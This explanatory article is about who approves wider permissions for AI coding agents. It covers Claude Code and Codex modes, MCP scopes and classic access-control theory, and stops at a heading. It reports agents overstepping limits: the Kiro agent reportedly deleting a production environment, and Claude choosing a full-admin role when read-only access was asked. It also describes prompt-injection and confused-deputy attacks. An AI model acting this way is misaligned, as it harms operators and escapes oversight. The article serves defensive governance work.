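# Who Decides When an AI Agent Gets More Permissions: Approvers, Quorums, Delays and Audits

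## What counts as widening an AI agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, without a person directing each one. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which files it can read, which programs it can run, which websites and company systems it can reach, and when it has to stop and ask. These limits usually change over time. For example, when an agent that only reads documents proves useful, someone may want it to edit them too, and someone else has to approve or refuse the request. Widening an agent's permissions means changing its limits so that it can do more, or can do the same things with less checking.

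Many software developers already face this question routinely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an AI agent works in a loop, planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs a person. Even a small task can lead it to ask whether it should look somewhere new. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a user asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the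 agent may realize it doesn't know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. Without expense software, for example, the model can still read a receipt but cannot file it. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. What an agent can do therefore depends on both the model's ability and the access its surroundings allow.

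Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, goes further and treats capability as a property of the model and harness together. One piece of evidence is an experiment with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Letting it work in a loop of several passes raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, above what the newer GPT-4 scored without the loop. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment varied the workflow, not the permissions, but it shows how much of an agent's performance can come from outside the model.

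### Permissions, grants and approvals

A *permission* is a specific operation or kind of access open to an agent, and something outside the model enforces it. A rule in the surrounding software that blocks the payroll folder limits what the agent can do, while a written instruction to leave the folder alone influences only what the model attempts. Anthropic says in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces permission rules and that instructions to the model don't change what the program allows.

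A *grant* is the decision to give an agent a permission, including the permission's scope, conditions and end date. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe it as handing the agent part of the user's own authority, within the organization's policy. A *standing permission* stays in force until someone removes it. An *action approval* is consent to one action and leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged.

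Zhou and Zhang use "approval" for both confirming a sensitive operation and expanding a grant, but one of their examples shows why the two need separate names. An assistant has permission to send a report to a partner company's contact. It looks in a trusted directory and finds that the contact is Alice, so the existing grant covers sending the report to her. The assistant then opens a document containing a request to copy the report to Bob as well. Sending it to Bob would require a wider grant, and the document has no authority to widen it, however relevant its text may be.

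In practice, the difference between an action approval and a grant can be a single click. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, it shows the user the command, `npm test`, and a short menu. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a rule with no end date to a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history). The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers the command with anything added after it. A user who picks this second option has made a grant, probably without thinking of it as one. Choosing to stop the prompts for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

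As a safeguard, Anthropic's menu offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. But a user can read the whole rule and still misjudge what it allows. The documentation warns about rules for programs that run other programs. For example, `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. `npm test` has a milder form of the same problem. It runs whatever script the project's configuration names, so an agent that can edit the project can change what the permission covers.

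Repeated single approvals also don't prove that a user wants a standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They argue that repeated clicks on "allow" may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a system should not assume from them that the user wants the same answer in future. Some saved rules grant no permission. A standing rule of "ask" leaves the user to decide on each action it covers when it comes up (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

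### How a grant widens

Suppose a company's software team uses a coding agent that can read one repository and nothing else. It explains the code and suggests changes, which a developer copies in by hand. The company could widen the agent's permissions in several ways.

Adding tools can widen an agent's permissions. Connecting the agent to the team's email lets it take a new kind of action, which is sending the code to someone.

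One way to widen an agent's permissions is to require fewer approvals. The agent can take the same actions as before, but a person reviews fewer of them first. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in its Copilot agent. A language model evaluates each request to run a command, reach a file path or open a web address, approves those it classifies as clearly safe, and leaves the rest to the user. Requiring fewer approvals is a separate change from expanding what the agent can access. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, while the sandbox (a walled-off space for running programs) limits what an action can touch once it runs. A team can loosen one while tightening the other, and practitioners seem to like that trade. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to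 grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

More network access adds risk from both outgoing and incoming data. An agent that finds a password left in the code has few places to send it if it is confined to the repository, but many if it can reach the internet. Web pages may also contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that a stranger planted to make the agent do something its user never asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists outbound network traffic, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that deserve a human checkpoint.

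Duration is easy to overlook because nothing visible changes when access meant for an afternoon lasts until somebody remembers to remove it. The agencies describe a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organization checked only at launch. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

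An agent also acts under some identity, meaning an account or set of credentials. Moving the coding agent from its own narrow account to an administrator's gives it all of the administrator's permissions at once, without anyone listing them. It also makes the logs harder to interpret, because the agent's actions and the administrator's now look alike. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys.

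Giving an agent the right to pass on its access also widens its permissions. Many agents can start other agents and give them part of the work. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, separates what an agent can see and touch from its power to change the organization around it, for example by approving, granting or creating new agents. In Zhu's design, a sub-agent receives only a reduced share of its parent's access, for one task and a limited time, and cannot enlarge it. Zhu has tried this only in a prototype and small tests. Even when each sub-agent's access is limited, the shares can add up to more than the parent was allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates to two others, each limited to one item. Each buys one, so together they buy two.

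An agent's permissions can widen without anyone deciding to widen them. A tool may keep its name but start forwarding data to an outside service. The system may also drop a limit when it turns a user's permission into a credential. In another case from Zhou and Zhang, the user permits the agent to send one summary to Alice, the system turns this into a credential that means "may send mail", and the mail service correctly accepts a message to anyone.

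A change of model is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the coding agent's supplier replaces the model with a stronger one overnight. The rules stay the same, so in the strict sense nobody has widened a permission. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that a single model generation can meaningfully shift what agents are able to do, and a system that knows more commands and can chain them can do more with permission to run them. The new model may also make fewer mistakes, but whoever approved the old grant relied on evidence about a different system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes of model, tools and access. A new model should therefore prompt a fresh review of the grant, even when its wording stays the same.

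### Three ideas from computer security

*Least privilege* is the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The agencies' example of a breach is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Agents complicate the principle because they choose how to do a task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that pulls a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Even if the second plan needs every one of its permissions, the task doesn't need them. In their notation, the agent should look for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and whose required permissions A(π) fall inside the current grant G, and propose a wider grant only if it finds none. An approver could usefully ask whether anyone has looked for a way to do the job with the access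 the agent already has.

*Separation of duties* means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. In a software team, one developer writes a change and another reviews it before release. The agencies apply this to AI agents by proposing distinct roles, such as one agent that reads and another that acts. The same principle applies to granting permissions. Under the agencies' guidance, agents may not modify their own privileges, and a person who requests wider permissions is a poor choice as the only approver.

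*Privilege escalation* means gaining more access than one had, whether by an authorized step or by a flaw. A person may also gain access through an agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider without administrator rights asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a *confused deputy*. Overreach within a grant is a different problem. One practitioner described to Salerno and colleagues giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, then finding that it had changed others. This was not escalation, because the grant already covered more than the task required.

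### One team, three requests

The team with the read-only coding agent now makes three requests, some weeks apart. It asks for write access, so developers can stop copying changes in by hand. It asks for open internet access, so the agent can look up documentation and download software packages. It also asks for the right to deploy to production (release code to the live service that customers use).

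Practitioners already treat write access as a bigger permission than read access. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 98% were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 77% said they check requests to write, delete or raise privileges more carefully. Write access can also be limited. GitHub's coding agent, for instance, can save changes to a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, but cannot push them straight to the main one. Internet access means that code can be sent out and other people's instructions can reach the agent. Permission to deploy removes the last step a person had to take before the agent's work reached customers.

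Each request looks small compared with the one before it, but together they turn an agent that could only read one repository into one that can take an instruction from a web page, write it into the code and release the result. An approver who considers only the latest request will miss this combined effect.

For each of these requests, the company must decide who approves it, how many people have to agree, how long to wait after approval before the permission takes effect, and what record to keep. The repository's owner may be the right person to approve write access, but an open connection concerns the security team, and a release concerns whoever answers for the live service. The number who must agree may be set as a quorum, a minimum number out of a named group. The record covers the scope, the reasons, the evidence, the names and the end date.

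Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Those conditions are reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether a particular agent meets them. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" approves the permission alone and without a wait, and the record is a line in a settings file. That may well be enough for running a project's tests, but it would be a weak basis for letting an agent release code to customers.

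## How do AI agents get wider permissions today?

A developer using Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding agents can make most of these changes alone, in a few keystrokes. An employer can set limits, and the supplier sets the defaults for new sessions.

### Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask the user before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Later versions of Claude Code extended this default to terminal sessions on every plan. The change applied automatically, except that developers who had already picked another starting mode kept it, and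 organizations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in the older Manual mode.

Anthropic documents six permission modes:

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | How a session gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project and a fixed set of read-only commands | Keyboard shortcut or setting |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | Keyboard shortcut or setting |
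| Plan | Research, with edits normally blocked until the user approves a plan | Keyboard shortcut or setting |
| Auto | Most of what the classifier lets through | Usual default |
| Don't ask | Routine reads and whatever the rules already allow, with everything else refused | Launch option or setting |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Only if the user enabled it at launch or in settings |

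Pressing Shift+Tab moves a running session from one mode to the next, and entering auto mode takes no confirmation. A user can also switch to auto mode when answering a prompt, by choosing the option that approves the pending command and sends later ones to the classifier. Bypass mode requires confirmation only the first time, when a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. The program saves the answer and skips the dialog afterwards. Settings files inside a project can't turn on either mode, so a downloaded repository can't put a user's session into auto or bypass mode.

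Developers can also write rules for particular commands. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule. A team can keep its rules in a shared file in the repository. According to Anthropic, allow rules in that file take effect on a colleague's machine only after the colleague accepts a dialog that lists them. One developer therefore writes the rules, and each colleague approves them when opening the folder, probably while thinking about other work.

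An installed extension, called a "mod", can also approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, if the machine has no managed settings (limits set by an administrator) and the user hasn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise account.

Anthropic has made it harder for an agent to widen its own permissions. Claude Code treats the folder with its settings as a protected path, and no allow rule in a settings file can approve writes there in advance. In auto mode, a classifier blocks commands that grant cloud or repository permissions, start another agent with its checks turned off, or type into Claude Code's own interface. Bypass mode removes these restrictions and allows writes to protected paths without approval, so an agent can normally edit the file that stores its own allow rules.

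An administrator can restrict all this through managed settings, which override a developer's own files with a few exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, an organization's Owners and Primary Owner can edit the centrally delivered version. They open the console, write the settings and save them. No step requires a second Owner's consent, although the change applies to every user in the organization and usually reaches running sessions within an hour. The console also doesn't let an Owner set different limits for different teams, such as finance and engineering.

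An administrator can use `defaultMode` to set the mode in which sessions start, as the company Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Developers can still switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab, or override the default by naming a mode on the command line at launch. To prevent them from using a mode, the administrator has to disable it with `disableAutoMode` or `disableBypassPermissionsMode`. Another setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes the program ignore permission rules in developers' own settings.

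Claude Code can also run without the organization's restrictions on a new machine. If it has never fetched the organization's settings and the fetch fails, by default it shows a warning and starts without them. An administrator can make it exit instead.

### Codex

OpenAI's Codex also keeps its sandbox separate from its approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the usual setup, in which Codex can edit files and run commands inside the current project, with network access off. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

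OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to the permission settings, describes three choices. Under "Ask for approval", the user answers each request to go beyond the project. Under "Auto-review", a reviewing model answers instead, and the sandbox stays the same. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the review, so the agent can edit any file on the computer and use the network without asking anyone. In the desktop app, Auto-review and Full access each appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

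OpenAI has also withdrawn Codex's `--full-auto` option, which let the agent write in the project with no approval step. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, warns that automated jobs still using it will fail. Their owners now have to write `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never` instead. This gives the agent the same access, but anyone who reads the script can see that nobody approves its actions.

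OpenAI's *Managed configuration* lets administrators set "managed defaults", which users can change during a session, and "requirements", which users can't override. For example, a requirement can be a list of allowed sandbox modes that leaves out full access. Administrators can also add rules for particular commands, but only rules that prompt or forbid. They can give different groups different requirements, which Anthropic's console doesn't yet offer. Codex has a similar gap at startup, because it runs without the centrally managed requirements if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy.

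OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer Codex feature, still in beta, that replaces the older sandbox settings with named profiles combining file and network rules. An administrator can list the profiles that users may choose. Codex refuses any profile not on the list, so a software update can't give users a new profile that the administrator hasn't approved. Ordinary settings files are less strict. If a company defines a profile covering one folder and a user adds a second folder under the same profile name, Codex applies the profile to both.

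In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox and sends approval requests to the reviewing model. It also manages network access centrally, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. This leaves some room for routine work, but individual users don't control the agent's outer limits.

### Who decides in practice

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode became the default two months later.

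Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unrestricted use of the shell; in the second, about half did.

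In addition, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both developers who once saved a rule for `npm test` and developers who never see a prompt. A clearer sign of wide permissions is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. This is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of the sessions may also have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

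Even with these qualifications, the figures show that developers routinely approved their own requests without a colleague. The figures don't show how many of these developers worked under limits set by an administrator, but any such limits still let them approve many requests themselves.

Anthropic presents the usage figures as a reason to prefer auto mode, but it has a product to promote. Its case also rests on a study of 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command. The usage figures alone support only the narrower claim that asking about every action by default does not keep people making the approval decisions. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

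Auto mode also suspends some of the permissions users had granted. When a session enters it, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A permission that has been suspended for months may therefore take effect again when a developer presses Shift+Tab.

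### Asking an outside service for more

The settings above govern what an agent may do on a developer's machine. Access to an outside service, such as a document store, also depends on what that service allows. Many agents connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. MCP's authorization rules are optional. When a remote service uses them, the agent's software holds an access token, a digital pass with one or more *scopes*, each naming a kind of access, such as `files:read`.

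spinchange, in a summary of the specification, sets out how the software obtains these scopes. On first connecting, it asks for the scopes that the service named when it turned the connection away. If the service named none, the software requests every scope that the service advertises. The reasoning is that a general-purpose program can't know which scopes it will need, so the authorization server and the user should settle the matter on the consent screen. A user who wants to get on with the task may well accept the whole list.

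The protocol also lets software request more access later, through a procedure called step-up authorization. If an agent with `files:read` tries to save a change, the service refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scopes required. The software can then request a new token with wider access. An agent could therefore start with read access, and the user could consider write access when a task first requires it.

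In early 2026, granting an agent wider permissions during a session did not work reliably. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the program offered no way to consent to a wider scope mid-session, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. WunderGraph tested the official example program for one of the MCP toolkits and concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that the problem was not yet solved. These reports cover particular programs, and both may have improved since. But as long as asking for more permissions later is awkward, developers have a reason to ask for everything at the start.

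Step-up authorization starts only when a scope is missing. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls the tool `delete_production_database` with a token that includes `admin:write`, a scope the user granted three hours earlier when connecting the service. The request goes through because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. The service has no standard way to require a person to confirm they are still there first.

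The protocol requires the application that runs the agent to obtain consent for individual tool calls, but *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol cannot enforce this. The paper also notes that the protocol defines no way to limit consent to particular inputs or to revoke a permission already given. The application's developer decides how narrow "Always allow" is.

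### Access that nobody decided to give

Agents also gain access without sending a request to any approver, most simply by running under the account of the person who started them. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that runs on the user's own machine normally skips the authorization procedure and is supposed to use credentials already in its environment. If those include a developer's keys to the production database, the server can open it too.

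A rented cloud server often has its own account, and a program running on the server can ask for that account's credentials. An agent that does this may gain permissions that were not granted for its task or to its user. Recent versions of Claude Code block such requests by default in auto mode, along with attempts to read credentials that belong to the host machine. To allow them, an administrator has to describe the setup in the settings.

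An agent acting in good faith can choose broader permissions than its task needs. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude selected a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier blocked the change. Without a check like this, the only limit would have been whether the employee's own account could assign that role.

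*Scope creep* is the gradual spread of a permission beyond the use its approver intended. Li and colleagues describe an assistant that needs pricing data to answer a customer. The user allows it to use a file-search tool and, tired of prompts, picks "Always allow". Later the assistant uses the same tool to search the whole home directory. The application allows this because it recorded only the tool's name. Limiting the rule to the sales project may not help, because the limit may apply to where the agent is working when it calls the tool rather than to which files the tool can search.

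Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and offers narrower choices, such as permission to search one folder. It asks the user again when a call falls outside the limits they have already accepted. On the team's own set of 984 recorded tasks, it caught 99.4% of the calls that went too far and let 98.3% of the harmless ones run without a prompt. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 calls that went too far, or 95.5%. In a trial with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it came with a limited scope. This small trial suggests that some users grant too much because the menu has no narrower option.

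An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. An agent may prepare a message under a valid approval but send it after the recipient's details have changed or the user has withdrawn consent. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that a system must check authority when an action takes effect, not only when the agent plans it.

An outsider can use prompt injection to misuse an agent's access, much as the insider in the earlier confused deputy example did by having a patching agent delete firewall logs. In 2025, a malicious prompt turned up in a code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Amazon traced this to a token in the project's build system whose scope was too wide, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Whoever planted the prompt didn't need an account on any developer's computer if the assistant would follow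 the prompt using the access it already had there.

Ordinary permission checks are poor at catching this because the deputy's credentials are genuine. One design in Zhou and Zhang's survey keeps the credentials away from the agent. The user approves a precise description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. A planted instruction could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't use the credentials for anything the user hadn't approved. The user would still have to read the description carefully.

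### The Kiro outage of December 2025

A dispute between Amazon and the *Financial Times* in February 2026 centered on inherited access. The newspaper's article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

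According to the newspaper's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but The Decoder, relaying the account, reports that the engineers didn't need it in this case or in another recent outage involving an AI tool. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies the tool in that other case as Amazon Q Developer. The Stack quotes a senior employee who said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and who called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

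Amazon disputed the story in a published reply, blaming user error. It said a role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) had been misconfigured, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

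Amazon also said the claim that a second event had "impacted AWS" was "entirely false", which is narrower than denying that a second event happened. According to a summary by Particle News, a news aggregator, Amazon attributed both incidents to user error and said the other one had not touched a customer-facing service. If that summary is right, there was a second incident of some kind, and the dispute is about where it happened and whether it counted as affecting AWS.

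The account of the deletion itself also relies on the newspaper's sources. TechTarget observed that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. Li and colleagues cite the case as showing that an agent could delete a production environment on its own, which is a stronger claim than the public record supports.

Amazon is right that the role mattered. With narrower permissions, neither the agent nor a careless engineer could have deleted the environment. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production and that such access calls for peer review whether or not AI is involved. On this view, the failure came before Kiro started work, when somebody set up a role that was too broad and nobody noticed.

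A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. If Kiro asks by default before acting, then somebody had turned the prompts off, somebody approved the deletion, or the safeguard failed. Amazon hasn't said which. The senior employee's remark about engineers not intervening best fits the first possibility, which would mean that a person had let the agent act without asking, as well as giving it wider access.

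Many people have permissions that they would hesitate to use. An engineer asked to fix a fault in a live system, for example, would probably think twice before deleting the system. An agent given the engineer's role gets the same permissions but may not have the same hesitation. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if they aren't, a role that was tolerable for a cautious person may be too broad for an agent working unattended.

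The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. An agent was using a role that was too broad, and no second person had to agree. Amazon's remedy fits this combined account better than it fits a simple configuration error. Correcting the role would have fixed the error, but Amazon also added other safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", which addresses the missing second approval that the *Financial Times* described.

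The Stack noted that Amazon did not define "peer" or say whether the new rule covers access for agents. The rule could mean that a colleague reviews each change to production (an action approval) or that a colleague reviews who gets production access (a grant). Someone reviewing each change might have stopped the deletion, but someone reviewing access could have approved the same role as reasonable for an experienced engineer without knowing that an agent would use it.

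## How do conventional computer systems control who may grant a privilege?

Conventional systems treat the authority to grant or refuse a privilege as a separate permission from the privilege itself. For example, a developer who can deploy code to production can't necessarily let a teammate do so, and a security officer who assigns the right to deploy may be unable to deploy anything.

The Graham-Denning scheme, an early design for controlling access, uses an asterisk to mark rights that a user can pass on. As *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) describes it, a user with the right `read` over a file can read it. A user with `read*` can also give others `read`, or `read*` so that they can pass it on in turn. The file's owner can grant either. Giving a coding agent `read*` over a repository would therefore let it decide which other agents could see the code.

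Systems also differ in how much control they give owners over access. Under *discretionary access control*, a file's owner decides who else may use it. Under *mandatory access control*, a central policy sets limits that the owner can't override, so an officer who writes a secret report can't share it with someone who lacks the clearance. Many organizations need some of each. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) gives the example of a project team whose members share documents freely, but only the project leader may let an outsider read them. Claude Code similarly lets developers write their own allow rules within limits that an administrator sets.

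### Can a right leak?

An owner who grants a right may want to know who else could end up with it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, framed this question mathematically by describing a system as an *access matrix*, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

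Suppose Dana owns the software team's repository and is thinking of giving the coding agent write access. A separate release program reads the repository and deploys the code.

| | Repository | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | own | |
| Coding agent | read | |
| Release program | read | deploy |

One command, which comes from Harrison and colleagues, lets the owner of an object give anyone any right to it except ownership. A second command reflects how this team makes releases. The release program runs a script stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the script can deploy whatever they like:

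```
command CHANGE_SCRIPT(x, program, repository, service)
  if write in (x, repository)
     and read in (program, repository)
     and deploy in (program, service)
  then enter deploy into (x, service)
```

Dana uses the first command to give the agent `write`. The agent can then use the second to put `deploy` in its own row, although nobody approved a request to let it deploy.

In the 1976 paper's terms, a command *leaks* a right when it adds the right to a cell that didn't have it, and a matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are intentional, including Dana's grant of `write`. To find the unwelcome ones, an analyst has to set aside people who could leak a right but can be trusted not to. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting their rows. Li and Tripunitara show that this is a mistake, because an untrusted user may work through a trusted one.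 For example, the release program does only what the team built it to do, but if the analyst deletes its row, the second command can't run and the analyst misses the leak. Li and Tripunitara instead keep trusted users in the matrix and assume only that these users won't start any changes themselves.

A computer can check a matrix this small by trying every possible matrix. With three rows, two columns and four possible rights, there are 24 yes-or-no entries, which allow about 16.8 million matrices. But if commands can add rows, as they must when agents start other agents, the number of possible matrices has no limit. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak.

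Their proof uses the commands to imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the matrix, and each row "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. One right stands for the symbol in a cell, and another marks the machine's position and current state. For each rule of the machine, a command checks for the rights that stand for the old symbol and state and replaces them with the new ones. When the machine moves past the last cell that has a row, a command adds another row. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state, so no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary right will leak.

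In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors elsewhere in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, but this result stands. No checker can decide whether every system is safe, but people can still prove that a particular system is, sometimes with a very short proof. In one of their examples, Alice owns a file, and the only command that gives anyone `read` requires the giver to own the file and already have `read`. Nobody has `read` at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

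Designers can also restrict the commands so that an algorithm always works:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|
| No command creates users, programs or files | Yes, but it may take impractically long | The system can't grow |
| Each command makes a single change | Yes | No command can create an agent and record its owner |
| No command removes anything, and each checks at most one cell | Yes | No rule can depend on rights in two different cells |
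| No command removes anything, and each checks at most two cells | No | |
| No command removes anything, everything has a fixed type, and creation never leads back to an earlier type | Yes | An agent can't start another of its own type |

A ban on removing rights is more practical than it sounds because, as Sandhu notes, an analyst can ignore a removal if someone can grant the right again. The more serious difficulty is that ordinary rules often check several cells, as the release command does. Sandhu concluded that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases of the 1976 model, and proposed fixed types to avoid this. Under a related model of Sandhu's, a program may even create others of its own type, provided that each new one starts with no more rights than its creator had. Ownership rules need not prevent analysis either. Li and Tripunitara gave an algorithm for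 the whole Graham-Denning scheme whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

These analyses assume that untrusted users will try every command available to them. That is too pessimistic for most employees, but sensible for an agent that reads web pages and may follow a stranger's instructions.

### Rules about who may assign a role

Large organizations rarely fill in a matrix cell by cell. They attach permissions to *roles*, such as engineer or project lead, and assign people to the roles. This raises the question of who may assign which role to whom. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, answered it with a second set of roles, called administrative roles, and rules of the form

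`can_assign(administrative role, condition, roles that it may assign)`

The condition concerns the roles that a user already has. In one of the paper's examples, a project's security officer can make somebody an engineer on the project only if that person already belongs to the engineering department. The officer can't appoint the project lead, which takes a more senior administrator. Sandhu and colleagues define a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", so the rules can cover the software team's coding agent:

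- `can_assign(RepositoryOwner, CodeReader, {CodeWriter})`
- `can_assign(SecurityOfficer, CodeReader ∧ ¬Deployer, {OpenInternet})`
- `can_assign(ReleaseManager, CodeWriter ∧ ¬OpenInternet, {Deployer})`

Under the third rule, a release manager may let the agent deploy if it can already write code (∧ means "and") and doesn't have open internet access (¬ means "not"). This guards against the combined effect of the team's three requests. The second rule needs a matching condition, that the agent doesn't have the right to deploy, because otherwise it could get that right first and internet access a few weeks later.

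ARBAC97 checks the conditions only when an administrator assigns the role, so a user who later stops meeting them keeps it. Sandhu and colleagues defend this choice, partly because it lets somebody leave a department gradually. The choice is riskier for an agent whose supplier may replace the model overnight. The team could create a role called `Tested`, require it in every assignment rule, and remove it from the agent whenever the model changes. That would stop the agent from gaining further roles, but somebody would still have to remove the roles it already had.

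Removing a role has its own rules, and the person who assigned it may not be able to take it back completely. Senior roles include the permissions of junior ones, so a project lead who loses the engineer role still has an engineer's access. A "strong" revocation also removes the senior roles, but normally only if the administrator has authority over all of them. In the paper's example, the project's security officer can't remove a project lead's engineering access at all.

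An administrator can also widen an agent's access by adding a permission to a role it already has. If somebody lets every `CodeWriter` edit the release script, the rules about `Deployer` no longer protect the live service. ARBAC97 has separate rules for adding permissions to roles and for placing one role above another. All of these rules depend on who holds the administrative roles, and Sandhu and colleagues leave that choice to the chief security officer.

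### Access for a few hours

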